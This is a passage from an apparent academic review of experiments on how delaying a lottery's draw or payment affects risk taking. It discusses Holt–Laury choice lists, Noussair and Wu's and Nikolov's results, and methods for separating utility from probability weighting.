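The null result is precise, but it concerns news about a stranger's earnings. The participants had no money at stake and so perhaps little to hope for or dread. The computer also drew every group's outcomes at the end of the session, so only the date of the announcement differed. The result is good evidence that a delay in hearing the outcome does not by itself make people more willing to gamble for others, but it is weaker evidence about people waiting for a draw that will decide their own income.

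### What a design has to control

An experimenter should keep the interval between the choice and the draw the same for every lottery when measuring the effect of a later payment, and keep the payment date the same when measuring the effect of a later draw. In either case, the experimenter should tell participants both when the outcome will be determined and when they will hear it.

Experimenters often pay for only one decision, or pay only some participants, so they also have to set a date for the random selection. Learning that one's lottery has been selected resolves part of the uncertainty about payment. At the first visit, Meissner and Pfeiffer selected the decision that counted, so only the coin toss remained uncertain. Cappelen and colleagues told participants about the selection together with the outcome. If a study announces the selection at the session and holds the draw months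 later, participants with a delayed lottery learn about the selection and the outcome months apart, while those with an immediate lottery learn both within minutes.

Even when the draw is early, a winner still has to wait for the money, so survival risk, the perceived chance that the payment never arrives, remains. A late draw may also reduce the appeal of a 90% chance much more than that of a 10% chance, so comparing draw dates at a single probability can't show whether people have become more pessimistic, less sensitive to probability, or both.

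## Measuring with a list of paired lotteries

Noussair and Wu measured risk attitudes with a choice list, a table of ordered choices in which the row where a person switches shows how much risk she will accept. They took the list from Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, and multiplied its payoffs by five. Each of the ten rows offers a safer lottery that pays $10 or $8 and a riskier one that pays $19.25 or $0.50. Within a row, both lotteries have the same chance of the higher payoff. That chance rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last:

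| Row | Chance of the higher payoff | Average payoff, safer lottery | Average payoff, riskier lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $8.20 | $2.38 |
| 4 | 40% | $8.80 | $8.00 |
| 5 | 50% | $9.00 | $9.88 |
| 6 | 60% | $9.20 | $11.75 |
| 7 | 70% | $9.40 | $13.63 |
| 10 | 100% | $10.00 | $19.25 |

A risk-neutral person makes four safe choices and switches in row 5, where the riskier lottery first has the higher average payoff. A risk-averse person switches later. Everyone should have switched by row 10, which is a choice between a sure $10 and a sure $19.25.

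### From the switching row to a coefficient

Holt and Laury convert the number of safe choices into a range for the coefficient r of a power utility function, u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r). A higher r again means more risk aversion.

A person with r = 0.5 has utility proportional to the square root of the amount. In row 6, her expected utility is 0.6 × √10 + 0.4 × √8 = 3.03 from the safer lottery and 0.6 × √19.25 + 0.4 × √0.50 = 2.92 from the riskier one, so she chooses the safer lottery. In row 7 the values are 3.06 and 3.28, and she switches. She therefore makes six safe choices, as would anyone with an r between 0.41 and 0.68. Someone with an r below this range would already choose the riskier lottery in row 6, and someone with an r above it would still choose the safer one in row 7. The ranges are the same for both versions of the list, because multiplying every payoff by five multiplies all these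 utilities by the same factor.

### The same list at two dates

In the main version of Noussair and Wu's experiment, 44 of the 63 participants filled in the list twice, once for lotteries played that day and once for lotteries played three months later. They completed the second sheet before learning any results. For each list, they rolled a ten-sided die once to select the row that counted and again to determine the payoff. Both rolls for the later list took place on the return visit, so the choice of row was delayed along with the draw and the payment.

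The paper gives every participant's number of safe choices, which makes it possible to set the two distributions beside the ranges for r:

| Safe choices | Range of r | Participants, list for today | Participants, list for three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | below −0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.95 to −0.49 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 10 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 9 | 9 |
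| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 15 | 15 |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3 | 1 |
| 9–10 | above 1.37 | 0 | 1 |

The distributions look much alike, and the evidence for an effect of delay comes from comparing each person's choices. Of the 44 people, 17 (38.6%) made fewer safe choices for the later lotteries, four (9.1%) made more and 23 made the same number. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 4 would have a probability of 0.007. Excluding the five people who answered inconsistently changes the split to 15 to 3 but hardly changes the probability.

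Thirteen of the 17 moved by only one row, and the average number of safe choices fell from 5.43 to 5.20. One participant rose from three safe choices to nine, and without that person the average would have fallen by 0.37 rather than 0.23.

Noussair and Wu regard 38.6% as a conservative estimate of how many people become more risk tolerant with delay, because the list misses small changes in attitude. The lower end of their 95% confidence interval is 24.3%. But some of the 17 people who became more risk tolerant probably moved by chance. Holt and Laury gave most of their participants the same low-stakes list at the start and end of a session, with a high-stakes list in between, and only about half made the same number of safe choices both times. That is close to the share in Noussair and Wu's experiment, where 23 of 44 made the same number of safe choices at both dates. However, Holt and Laury's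 participants moved up and down about equally often, whereas Noussair and Wu's mostly moved toward risk. If four people in each direction moved by chance, the delay changed the answers of about 13 of the 44.

All participants filled in the list for that day first, so practice might explain the drift toward risk. Holt and Laury's data make this unlikely, since the average number of safe choices was 5.2 the first time and 5.3 the last. Noussair and Wu also point to earlier research in which people became more cautious after a previous task.

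### Moving both dates and doubling the stakes

Noussair and Wu's "Both Delayed" treatment, which has a front-end delay, also tested whether delay affects risk taking only when one of the lotteries is immediate. Of its 19 participants, five made fewer safe choices for the more distant lottery and none made more. Four of those five came from one session of nine people. One of the five answered inconsistently, and excluding that person doubles the p-value to 0.125.

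The "Double-Pay" treatment addressed the possibility that heavy discounting makes people take more risk with delayed prizes. If people discount the utility of the prizes, the discounting cancels out when they compare lotteries. But they might instead discount the amounts of money and then treat the gamble as a small one, and people take more risk when the stakes are small. Holt and Laury's participants made 5.2 safe choices on average when the top prize was $3.85, 6.0 when the cash prizes were 20 times as large, and 7.2 when they were 90 times as large. When the larger prizes were hypothetical, the averages barely changed.

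Noussair and Wu therefore had ten people compare the ordinary list, played that day, with a list played two months later that paid twice as much. The doubled payoffs would seem smaller only to someone who discounted at more than 6,300% a year. Three people made fewer safe choices on the later list, six made the same number, and one, who had answered inconsistently, made more. This is weak evidence, and Noussair and Wu only conjecture that discounting cannot explain their result.

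The same ten people also filled in lists at the ordinary stakes for the next day and for two months and a day later. Compared with the list for that day, two made fewer safe choices for the most distant lottery, two made more and six made the same number. This group showed no effect of delay at equal stakes, so it could reveal little about whether discounting causes such an effect.

### How large a change must be to show

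One row of the list covers a wide range of attitudes. People with r between 0.41 and 0.68 all make six safe choices, though their certainty equivalents for a 50% chance of €100 range from about €31 down to about €11. A person whose certainty equivalent rose from €12 to €30 with delay would give the same answers on the immediate and delayed lists, while a rise from €30 to €32 would change one answer.

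Researchers could add rows with finer steps around the points where people usually switch, but the choice of rows can affect the answers. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre found that deleting rows from the Holt–Laury list confounds the measurement, although deleting rows from lists they designed had no statistically significant effect. A study of delay should therefore at least use the same list at every date, as Noussair and Wu did.

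Another solution is to let people divide a sum of money, so that small changes in attitude can show up in the amounts. Nikolov used this method with 350 adults in Morogoro, Tanzania. Each participant planned how to split 2,000 Tanzanian shillings, about $1.30, between a "savings" cup that returned the money and a "business" cup that had a 50% chance of returning five times the amount and otherwise returned nothing. The plan was binding, and participants carried it out by putting cash in the cups either on the same day or one, two, three or four weeks later, with 70 people randomly assigned to each date. The coin toss and payment took place on the same later date for everyone.

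The longer people had to wait to put the money in the cups, the more of it they planned to risk. The four groups with a delay put 128, 171, 215 and 268 more shillings in the business cup than the group without one, in order of increasing delay. With controls for characteristics such as age, patience and a separate measure of risk aversion, the differences were 110, 148, 184 and 226 shillings. All eight estimates were significant at the 1% level. With the controls, the four-week delay increased the amount by about 11% of the endowment, which is considerable for a change that affected neither the odds nor the date of payment.

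The figures without controls imply that people invested about 59% of the money when they acted on the same day and 72% when they acted four weeks later. Under expected utility with power utility, and ignoring people's other money, these shares correspond to r values of about 0.66 and 0.53. Both values are in the range for six safe choices, so the Holt–Laury list would not have detected this change in a typical participant.

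Nikolov studied a different delay from Noussair and Wu. He changed only the day on which people handled the cash and kept the dates of the coin toss and the payment fixed. A longer wait before investing therefore meant a shorter wait between investing and learning the outcome. Discounted expected utility predicts no effect of either change.

He suggests that people judge an investment against the discounted value of the money they are given to invest, so that losing money they will receive later hurts less. In his model, a person invests if the multiple k that a successful investment returns satisfies

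k > (1 + γ) × δ^(t₁ − t₂),

where γ is how much more a loss counts than an equal gain, δ is the weekly discount factor, t₁ is the week of investing and t₂ the week of payment. Postponing t₁ lowers the required return. With the usual estimate of γ = 2 and the experiment's k = 5, however, everyone who discounts a four-week wait by less than 40% should invest the whole sum whatever the delay. Most people discount far less than that over a month, yet the average participant invested two-thirds. Nikolov acknowledges that his design cannot rule out other explanations.

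### People who switch back

Under expected utility, a person who takes the riskier lottery in one row should take it in every later row, because the higher payoff becomes more likely down the list. Eight of Noussair and Wu's 63 participants broke this rule by returning to the safer lottery further down, nearly all of them in only one row. In Holt and Laury's experiment, 28 of 212 people did so the first time they saw the low-stakes list, and 14 did so the last time.

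Both pairs of researchers used the total number of safe choices as the score, even for people who switched back. Someone who chooses the safe lottery in rows 1 to 5 therefore gets the same score as someone who chooses it in rows 1 to 4 and again in row 6, although the second person's answers do not identify a single switching point. Dropping people who switched back changes the averages little in either study, but in small samples, such as the Both Delayed treatment, it removes a noticeable share of the data.

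An experimenter can avoid the problem by allowing each participant only one switch. Goeree and García-Pola (2023) did this with 72 participants in *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion*. This makes the data tidier, but they no longer show which participants were confused or indifferent across several rows.

### What the number of safe choices measures

The ranges for r assume power utility. Holt and Laury's own results contradict this assumption, because r rose with the stakes, which should not happen under power utility. Goeree and García-Pola tested the conversion of choices into r more directly by pairing lotteries with the same average payoff. For example, one lottery gave a 21% chance of $1, a 16% chance of $16 and a 63% chance of $21, and the other gave a 25% chance of $1 and a 75% chance of $21. Both average $16, but the second splits the 16% chance of $16 between $1 and $21. Under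 expected utility, anyone with concave utility prefers the first. A companion choice moved the chance of $21 to $16 and $38.50 in the same way. Participants faced six such pairs of choices.

On a Holt–Laury list, 69% of participants made five or more safe choices and so appeared risk averse. In the paired lotteries, only 30% of their answers fit a concave utility function, and the number of safe choices on the list did not predict which participants gave those answers. Goeree and García-Pola point out that someone can make any number of safe choices if their utility function is steep at both ends and flat in the middle, so that $16 and $21 seem much the same to them. But only two of the 72 participants answered all six cases the same way, as expected utility requires, so the mismatch may also come from probability weighting or noise.

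This criticism affects the coefficient more than the comparison between dates. If a person refuses the riskier lottery at a 60% chance today but accepts it at a 60% chance in three months, she is more willing to take that risk when it is delayed, whatever the shape of her utility function. Noussair and Wu's counts therefore do not depend on assuming power utility.

But we can't tell from the counts why she changed. Suppose someone has linear utility but weights probabilities. The safer lottery is worth 8 + 2w(p) to her and the riskier one 0.50 + 18.75w(p), so she switches once w(p) exceeds about 0.45. The starting curve from the first section's table of weights gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.42 and a 60% chance a weight of 0.48, so she makes five safe choices. The list therefore assigns her an r between 0.15 and 0.41, although her utility is linear.

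If delay makes her more optimistic, so that a 50% chance gets a weight of 0.50, she makes four safe choices. If delay instead makes her more sensitive to probability, the weight rises to 0.47 and she also makes four. Someone who doesn't weight probabilities, but whose r falls from 0.2 to 0.1, also moves from five safe choices to four.

The more optimistic person now finds a 10% chance more attractive and the more sensitive person finds it less attractive, but their choices in the first row don't show this, because the weight on the 10% chance would have to more than double before either of them took the riskier lottery there. To tell such people apart, an experimenter needs a measure that also responds to small changes at low probabilities, such as a certainty equivalent for each of several lotteries.

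## Measuring utility and probability weighting separately

Certainty equivalents for several lotteries can show whether delay changes how people value money or how they weight probabilities, if the experimenter varies the amounts and the probabilities one at a time.

1. Hold the probability fixed, vary the amounts and find the same-date certainty equivalent of each lottery. Together, the answers give the utility curve and the weight on that one probability.
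2. Hold the amounts fixed, with nothing as the lower payoff, and vary the probability. Each new certainty equivalent gives a weight, w(p) = u(certainty equivalent) / u(prize).
3. Repeat both steps for lotteries at a later date, and compare the utility curves and the weighting curves.

Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2008) developed the first step in *A tractable method to measure utility and loss aversion under prospect theory*. Economists call this step semi-parametric because it assumes a formula for utility, usually the power function u(x) = x^θ, but none for the weighting curve.

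### A worked example with a 50% chance

Suppose that a participant finds a 50% chance of €100, and otherwise nothing, as good as €36.9, with everything paid today. She finds a 50% chance of €100, and otherwise €50, as good as €71.6. Under rank-dependent utility, each answer gives an equation for the weight on a 50% chance:

€100 or nothing: w(0.5) = 36.9^θ / 100^θ

€100 or €50: w(0.5) = (71.6^θ − 50^θ) / (100^θ − 50^θ)

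Either equation can be satisfied at any θ by choosing a suitable weight, so one answer is not enough. But the weight must be the same in both:

| θ | Weight implied by €100 or nothing | Weight implied by €100 or €50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Both answers fit u(x) = x^0.8 and w(0.5) = 0.45. Suppose the draw, the prizes and the sure amounts are all delayed by a year, and her certainty equivalents rise to €44.2 and €75.1. The same calculation again gives a power of 0.8, but the weight rises to 0.52. The delay has made her more optimistic about winning but has not changed how she values money.

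An experimenter who assumed expected utility and asked only about the €100-or-nothing lottery would reach the opposite conclusion. With the weight fixed at 0.5, the power alone has to explain her answers, so it comes out at about 0.69 today and 0.85 for the later date, as if her utility had become less curved. The €100-or-€50 lottery reveals the mistake. On its own, it would require a power of about 0.2 today and slightly more than 1 for the later date, so no single power fits both of today's answers under expected utility.

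This method needs the lower payoff of €50. With power utility, a person values a 50% chance of winning a prize or nothing at the same share of the prize, here 36.9%, whatever its size. Asking about €200 or nothing would therefore yield €73.8 and no new information. Idzikowska and colleagues could not have separated the two curves by using larger prizes alone.

### The first step with real participants

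In the 2008 experiment, Abdellaoui and colleagues asked 48 graduate students in France about six pairs of amounts, each with a 1/2 and a 2/3 chance of the larger amount. All the lotteries were immediate. The median certainty equivalents of the 47 students they analyzed, in euros, were:

| Amounts | 1/2 chance of the larger | 2/3 chance of the larger |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 or 0 | 900 | 1,115 |
| 4,000 or 0 | 1,810 | 2,235 |
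| 6,000 or 0 | 2,525 | 2,625 |
| 10,000 or 0 | 4,215 | 4,365 |
| 10,000 or 6,000 | 7,810 | 8,235 |
| 10,000 or 8,000 | 8,900 | 9,115 |

They used least squares to find the power and the weight that best matched each student's six answers at a given probability. For a 1/2 chance, the median power was 0.86 and the median weight was 0.46. For a 2/3 chance, the median weight was 0.53.

If the method works, a person's utility curve should not depend on the probability used to measure it. The curves from the two probabilities did not differ significantly (p = 0.49). Under expected utility they did differ, with a median power of 0.80 at the 1/2 chance and 0.53 at the 2/3 chance. The power function fits the medians better at the 1/2 chance than at the 2/3 chance. With a 1/2 chance of a prize or nothing, the students' valuations stayed between 42% and 45% of the prize, close to the constant share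 that power utility implies. With a 2/3 chance, the share fell from 56% to 44% as the prize grew. Two other formulas for utility did not fit significantly better.

Overestimating the curvature of utility also makes people seem more patient than they are. Curved utility can explain why people who are not very impatient take the earlier payment, as in the earlier choice between $71.50 now and $80 later. In *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences in an Integrated Framework*, Abdellaoui, Kemel and colleagues (2018) estimated a discount rate of about 6% a year for 100 students in Berlin assuming expected utility, and 14% after allowing for probability weighting.

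### From single weights to a curve

Suppose that the participant in the worked example also values a 10% and a 90% chance of €100, and otherwise nothing. Her utility is x^0.8, so each weight is (certainty equivalent / 100)^0.8:

| Chance of €100 | Equivalent today | Weight today | Equivalent later | Weight later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €11.5 | 0.18 | €16.8 | 0.24 |
| 50% | €36.9 | 0.45 | €44.2 | 0.52 |
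| 90% | €74.6 | 0.79 | €78.7 | 0.83 |

The same lottery can be used to measure both utility and probability weights. Somasundaram and Eli measured utility with six lotteries with a 25% chance, and probability weights with five lotteries that paid €100 with different probabilities. The 25% chance of €100 belonged to both sets, so they needed ten lotteries for each payment date. However, they measured present certainty equivalents, so their weights for delayed lotteries include the effect of waiting.

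To summarize the weights, researchers often fit the two-parameter version of Prelec's function,

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

Here α again measures sensitivity. The multiplier β measures pessimism, and a higher β lowers the whole curve. In the example, α is 0.65 at both dates, while β falls from 1.01 to 0.83, which moves the point where the curve crosses the diagonal from 36% to 56%.

At a probability of 1/e, about 37%, −ln p equals 1, and the weight is exp(−β) whatever the value of α. So β sets the height of the curve at that point, and α tilts the curve around it. Abdellaoui, l'Haridon and Zank (2009), in *Separating Curvature and Elevation*, proposed a family of functions whose two parameters describe independent properties, as do the parameters in Pan and colleagues' function.

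When there are only a few probabilities, it is safer to compare the weights across dates directly, without fitting a function to them. A fitted function averages out some of the noise by using all the answers at once, but it can force the weights into a shape they do not have. Either way, the experimenter should estimate utility separately for each date, because applying today's utility curve to answers about later outcomes would make any change in utility look like a change in the weights. Kemel and Paraschiv measured both curves for immediate and delayed consequences and attributed the change in risk attitudes mainly to weighting.

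### Finding each certainty equivalent

Experimenters often find certainty equivalents by bisection, as Idzikowska and colleagues did. The computer raises or lowers the sure amount after each choice, halving the size of the change each time. For the 50% chance of €100, the participant in the example would take €50, refuse €25, take €37.50, refuse €31.25 and refuse €34.38. Her certainty equivalent then lies between €34.38 and €37.50, and the experimenter records the midpoint, about €35.94. Each additional question would halve this interval.

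Bisection is quick, but it can't recover from an early slip. If a participant accidentally chose the lottery over a sure €50, the computer would never offer her less than that afterwards, and after five questions it would record €51.56. The students in the 2008 experiment confirmed every choice and answered the first question again at the end, and the computer restarted the search if their answer had changed. They gave the same answer to the first question 95.6% of the time. When the experimenters repeated the third question, in which the sure amount was usually close to the certainty equivalent, only 66% of the answers matched.

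Somasundaram and Eli followed each bisection with a choice list that the computer had filled in from the participant's answers. Participants could change any choice before the researchers calculated the certainty equivalent from the final switching point. In the Berlin experiment, Abdellaoui and colleagues also showed participants the completed list and told them that the bisection was only an aid to filling it in. Every row had the same chance of counting for payment. If one of the bisection questions counted instead, participants who knew this could refuse early offers to get better ones.

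Researchers also include questions that reveal careless answers. In a dominance check, one option is better in every respect. Somasundaram and Eli offered a choice between a larger payment sooner and a smaller one later, and none of their 50 participants chose the smaller, later payment. They also repeated one question in each part of the experiment. Twelve people answered inconsistently, and the researchers dropped the three most inconsistent. The dominance check only detects inattention, whereas the repeated questions show how noisy attentive answers are.

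Even attentive people often choose differently when they face the same choice twice. Richard (2022), in *The nature of heterogeneity in risk attitudes*, used data from 139 students and employees of a university in Moldova who each chose between 70 pairs of lotteries. Five of the pairs appeared twice, and people made the same choice about 70% of the time. Richard treats this rate as the highest accuracy that a model with stable preferences could reach, but the limit should be higher. If people chose the option they really preferred 82% of the time, their repeated choices would match about 70% of the time, and a perfect model would predict 82% of the choices.

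### Paying for one choice

Most of these experiments pay each participant for at most one randomly selected choice. If every choice counted, participants could hedge by balancing a risky answer to one question with cautious answers to others. Paying for one choice also makes large stakes affordable, which experimenters need to measure utility because it is close to linear for small amounts. The 2008 experiment offered up to €10,000 but paid only one student, for one question, at a tenth of the stated amount. In Berlin, each participant had a 1 in 10 chance of being paid for a choice, with prizes of up to €500.

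This method assumes that participants treat each choice as the only one. Someone who weights probabilities might multiply the chance of being selected for payment by the chances in the lottery. With a 1 in 10 chance of payment, a sure amount becomes a 10% chance of that amount, and a 50% chance of €100 becomes a 5% chance. If the participant in the example reasoned this way, her fitted weighting curve would imply a certainty equivalent of about €67 rather than €37.

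Participants evidently don't fully combine the chance of being paid with the chances in the lottery. Somasundaram and Eli gave each person a 10% chance of payment, and the average certainty equivalent for a 50% chance of €100, paid the next day, was €29.50. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people paid for one random choice answered much like people paid for every choice. If some participants partly combine the chances, their certainty equivalents will be too high at every date, so this error affects comparisons between dates less than the level of either curve.

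### Estimates for one person or for the group

With two lotteries, a small error can change both estimates considerably. If the participant in the example had valued the €100-or-€50 lottery at €72.6 instead of €71.6, the calculation would have given a power of 0.75 and a weight of 0.47. That change in the weight is more than a quarter of the supposed effect of delay. Using more lotteries reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The estimated powers of the 47 students in the 2008 experiment ranged from 0.12 to 2.11, and the highest had a standard error of 0.85.

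Researchers can respond to this noise in three ways:

- **Individual estimation** fits a separate utility and weighting curve to each person's answers. It shows who changed between dates, but some of the differences it finds are only errors.
- **Pooled estimation** fits one set of parameters to everyone's answers. It is more stable, but the resulting curve may not describe any particular person. In the 2008 experiment, the pooled power was 0.81, compared with the median individual estimate of 0.86.
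- **Hierarchical estimation** assumes that each person's parameters come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution together with the individual values. This pulls extreme estimates toward the group, especially when a person's answers contain little information.

In a study of delay, a hierarchical model that draws a person's parameters for both dates from the same distribution will pull the two estimates toward each other and can hide part of the change between dates. Giving each date its own distribution avoids this.

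In Richard's hierarchical estimates, a model with one utility function for everyone predicted choices as well as a model with individual utility functions, but using one weighting function for everyone made the predictions much less accurate. People differed mostly in the elevation of their weighting curves. An experimenter who can ask each person only a few questions might therefore estimate one utility curve for the group and a weighting curve for each person. But Richard compared people, not dates. If the experimenter used the same utility curve for both dates, she would be assuming that delay does not affect utility, which is one of the things she wants to find out.

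### How random answers bend the curve

Random answers can look like probability weighting, even in a large sample. A choice list for a lottery on €100 usually runs from €0 to €100, so people who switch at a random row have an average certainty equivalent of €50 whatever the chance of winning. Suppose people value every lottery at its average payoff but answer at random 20% of the time. Their average certainty equivalents will be €18 for a 10% chance, €50 for a 50% chance and €82 for a 90% chance. An experimenter would see an inverse-S weighting curve, although nobody in the sample weights probabilities that way.

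This is a particular concern in studies of delay, because participants may think less carefully about distant payments. More random answers for the later date would make the curve look flatter, so people would seem less sensitive to probability and could seem more risk tolerant at a 50% chance. For the participant in the example, about 56% of her later answers would have to be random to raise her average certainty equivalent from €36.9 to €44.2. The same noise would lower her certainty equivalent for a 90% chance from €74.6 to about €61, but it actually rose to €78.7. An increase at both low and high chances is therefore good evidence that noise is not the cause.

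The Berlin experiment tested whether random answers can account for the inverse-S shape. Its lists had the same format as Holt and Laury's, so someone who switched at random would switch at a probability of 50% on average. In one list, a risk-neutral person would switch at about 10%, so random switching would look like risk aversion at a low probability. In another, a risk-neutral person would switch at 78%, so random switching would look like risk seeking at a high probability. Random answers would thus produce an S-shaped curve. The estimated curve still had the inverse-S shape, so random switching can't fully explain it.

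Researchers also include an error term when they estimate the curves. In the Berlin study, Abdellaoui and colleagues assumed that a person chooses the riskier lottery if its value exceeds that of the safer one by more than a random error, and that errors are larger when the payoffs are further apart. Under such a model, mistakes occur mostly when two options are close in value. Someone who picks a row without reading the list will also make mistakes when the better option is obvious, and some of those mistakes may distort the estimates of her preferences.

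## What separate measurements of utility and weighting found

In *Risk Preferences at Different Time Periods*, Abdellaoui, Diecidue and Öncüler measured utility and probability weighting for both immediate and delayed lotteries. For each lottery, which had two possible payoffs, they elicited the sure amount, paid on the same date, that people valued equally. Discounting therefore can't explain a difference between the immediate and delayed results.

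People valued the delayed lotteries more highly. When the three researchers estimated the utility and weighting curves separately, only the weighting curve differed significantly between dates, and it accounted for the whole effect. The researchers concluded that delay makes people more optimistic about their chances.

The three researchers delayed the draw and the payment together, whereas Öncüler and colleagues later fixed the payment date and moved only the draw.

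### Whether the curve rises or straightens

Describing the result as optimism suggests that the whole weighting curve moves up, but others have described it differently. Idzikowska and colleagues write that the curve became more linear as the delay grew, which is a change in sensitivity. Epper and Fehr-Duda say only that the effect seems to come from weighting rather than utility.

The weights at each probability help to settle the matter. Pan and colleagues tested five chances of winning the larger payoff, from 1/6 to 5/6. With delay, the weight on the 1/6 chance fell, the weight on 1/3 did not change significantly, and the weights on the other three rose. The table compares these changes with two hypothetical ones, calculated with Pan and colleagues' weighting function. Sensitivity σ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in one, and elevation η rises from 1/3 to 1/2 in the other.

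| Chance | Starting weight | More sensitive | More elevated | Change with delay, 2011 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.29 | Lower |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.41 | Not significant |
| 1/2 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Higher |
| 2/3 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.59 | Higher |
| 5/6 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 | Higher |

The pattern matches the column for sensitivity, but the evidence for sensitivity comes only from the two lowest probabilities. At the three higher ones, both changes raise the weights, and at 2/3 they produce the same weight.

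Estimates for individual participants agree with this reading. Abdellaoui, Diecidue and Öncüler fitted Prelec's function to each person's answers. Pan and colleagues report that sensitivity clearly tended to increase with delay, while the elevation parameter changed in no consistent direction. The 2011 paper also shows the curves of six participants. Delay mainly changes the curvature in five of them and seems to change the elevation in the sixth. Six people chosen for a graph are weak evidence, but their curves are consistent with the group's weights.

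The result at 1/3 is evidence about β, Prelec's elevation parameter. His curves with the same β all meet at a chance of about 37%, so α has little effect on the weight at 1/3. With β = 1, raising α from 0.65 to 0.8 lowers that weight only from 0.345 to 0.340. If the weight at 1/3 doesn't change, β can't have changed much either.

### Why "optimism" is also a fair description

Straightening the weighting curve raises average risk tolerance when most of the lotteries offer good odds. In the table, the five weights average 0.44 on the starting curve and 0.47 on the more sensitive one. Someone with linear utility would therefore value the five €100 lotteries at €47 on average instead of €44. Adding several lotteries with a small chance of winning would shrink or eliminate the rise.

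Whether this counts as a change in elevation also depends on where one measures the height of the curve. Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2010), in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, fit a straight line, c + s × p, to the weights between impossible and certain, and derive two indexes from it:

insensitivity a = 1 − s, and

pessimism b = 1 − s − 2c.

The height of the line at a 50% chance is c + s/2, so b is 1 minus twice that height. Applied to the five weights in each column of the table, the indexes come out as follows:

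| Curve | Insensitivity a | Pessimism b |
|---|---|---|
| Starting curve | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| More sensitive | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| More elevated | 0.38 | 0.00 |

The more sensitive curve is less pessimistic by this measure, although its elevation parameter η is unchanged. The curve rotates around a point at 1/3, so it must be higher at 1/2. The 2011 curve became steeper, keeping the same height at 1/3 and rising at 1/2.

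The disagreement between the summaries is thus partly about words, but it still matters for predictions about long shots. Someone with linear utility and the starting weighting curve values a 1/6 chance of €300, which pays €50 on average, at about €71. Delay lowers that value to €62 if it makes her more sensitive to probability, and increases it to €87 if it raises her curve.

According to Pan and colleagues, the 2011 paper traces the effect to the range of chances where people are pessimistic. They prefer to call the finding "relatively less risk aversion with delay", because delay reduced the underweighting of chances, a form of pessimism that leads to risk-averse choices. They add that delay also reduced the overweighting of the 1/6 chance. "Optimism" is therefore accurate for chances of one half or more but not for the 1/6 chance, which people became less optimistic about.

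### What the pattern says about utility and noise

A result that is "not significant" doesn't show that utility stayed the same. The pattern of weights gives a second reason to think that utility is not responsible. With a power utility function, the certainty equivalent of a chance p of winning x, and otherwise nothing, is

C = x × w(p)^(1/θ).

If delay changed only the curvature of utility, C would rise at every chance when utility became less curved (a higher θ) and fall at every chance when it became more curved. A change in utility alone therefore can't lower the value of a 1/6 chance and raise that of a 5/6 chance. Unless the fall at 1/6 was sampling error, the weighting curve must have changed.

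Careless answers about the distant future would make people look less sensitive to probability, but the 2011 participants looked more sensitive with delay, which also counts against carelessness as an explanation. Practice could have this effect if people always answered the questions about later dates last and had become more consistent by then, so the order of the dates matters in such a study.

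However, Pan and colleagues note that the curve keeps its inverse-S shape for delayed lotteries, only in a weaker form. Older experiments that they review support this. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma (1995) repeated a pair of choices from Kahneman and Tversky in which the second choice removes the same chance of the same prize from both options. Expected utility predicts that this changes nothing, but people's preferences shifted, even when every payoff came a year later. Bethany Weber and Gretchen Chapman (2005) found the same. In their study, a common delay also had no measurable effect on choices like the earlier ones between $3,000 and $4,000. If people weighted delayed chances by their probabilities, both anomalies should have disappeared.

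### Controlling for the date of the draw

Kemel and Paraschiv also compared risks with immediate and delayed consequences, controlling for discounting and the date of the draw. Their participants were more risk tolerant when the consequences were delayed. Under rank-dependent utility, the change came mainly from the weighting curve, which was more elevated for delayed consequences. They interpreted this as people being generally more optimistic about succeeding when the outcome is in the future.

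People in the 2011 experiment who valued delayed lotteries more highly might have enjoyed a few months of hope before the draw. Kemel and Paraschiv controlled for when people learned the outcome, so hope can't explain their result. The remaining explanations are the delay of the consequences themselves and anything else that comes with a later payment, such as doubt about receiving it or a change in the person's finances.

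The two studies agree that delay raises risk tolerance and that weighting matters more than utility. Abdellaoui, Diecidue and Öncüler attribute the whole effect to weighting, whereas Kemel and Paraschiv attribute most of it to weighting. The studies also differ about the weighting curve. A more elevated curve should raise the weights on both a 1/3 chance and a 1/6 chance, but in 2011 the first hardly moved and the second fell.

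Pan and colleagues' model can't represent Kemel and Paraschiv's finding. The model assumes that only sensitivity depends on the date and that the point where the curve crosses the diagonal stays fixed. Delay therefore can't change the weight on the probability at that point, or raise the weights on both sides of it. Pan and colleagues based this assumption mostly on the 2011 experiment, and they call the assumption's empirical basis "arguably thin".

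The delayed draw in the 2011 experiment doesn't easily explain the difference between the two studies, because Öncüler and colleagues found that a late draw by itself makes people less sensitive to probability and more pessimistic. For example, say the curve for an immediate lottery has η = 1/3 and σ = 0.5, and delaying both the draw and the payment raises only σ, to 0.7, which is roughly the 2011 pattern. Since a late draw lowers and flattens the curve, delaying only the payment must produce a higher and steeper curve than delaying both, perhaps with η = 0.45 and σ = 0.8. Delaying the payment alone should therefore increase both elevation and sensitivity. The increase in elevation fits Kemel and Paraschiv's result, but they don't attribute the effect to sensitivity. The mismatch could come from differences between participants or procedures, or from sampling error.

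Kemel and Paraschiv's conclusion also depends more on measuring utility well than the conclusion from the 2011 data does. A more elevated weighting curve raises certainty equivalents at every probability, but so does less curved utility, and only lotteries whose lower payoff is above zero can distinguish the two. In the 2011 data, certainty equivalents moved in opposite directions at low and high probabilities, which a change in utility alone cannot explain.

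### The Warsaw estimates with utility held constant

Idzikowska and colleagues also delayed the draw and the payment together and used same-date certainty equivalents, but their estimates mixed utility with elevation. One can separate the two by accepting the 2011 finding that utility doesn't change with delay.

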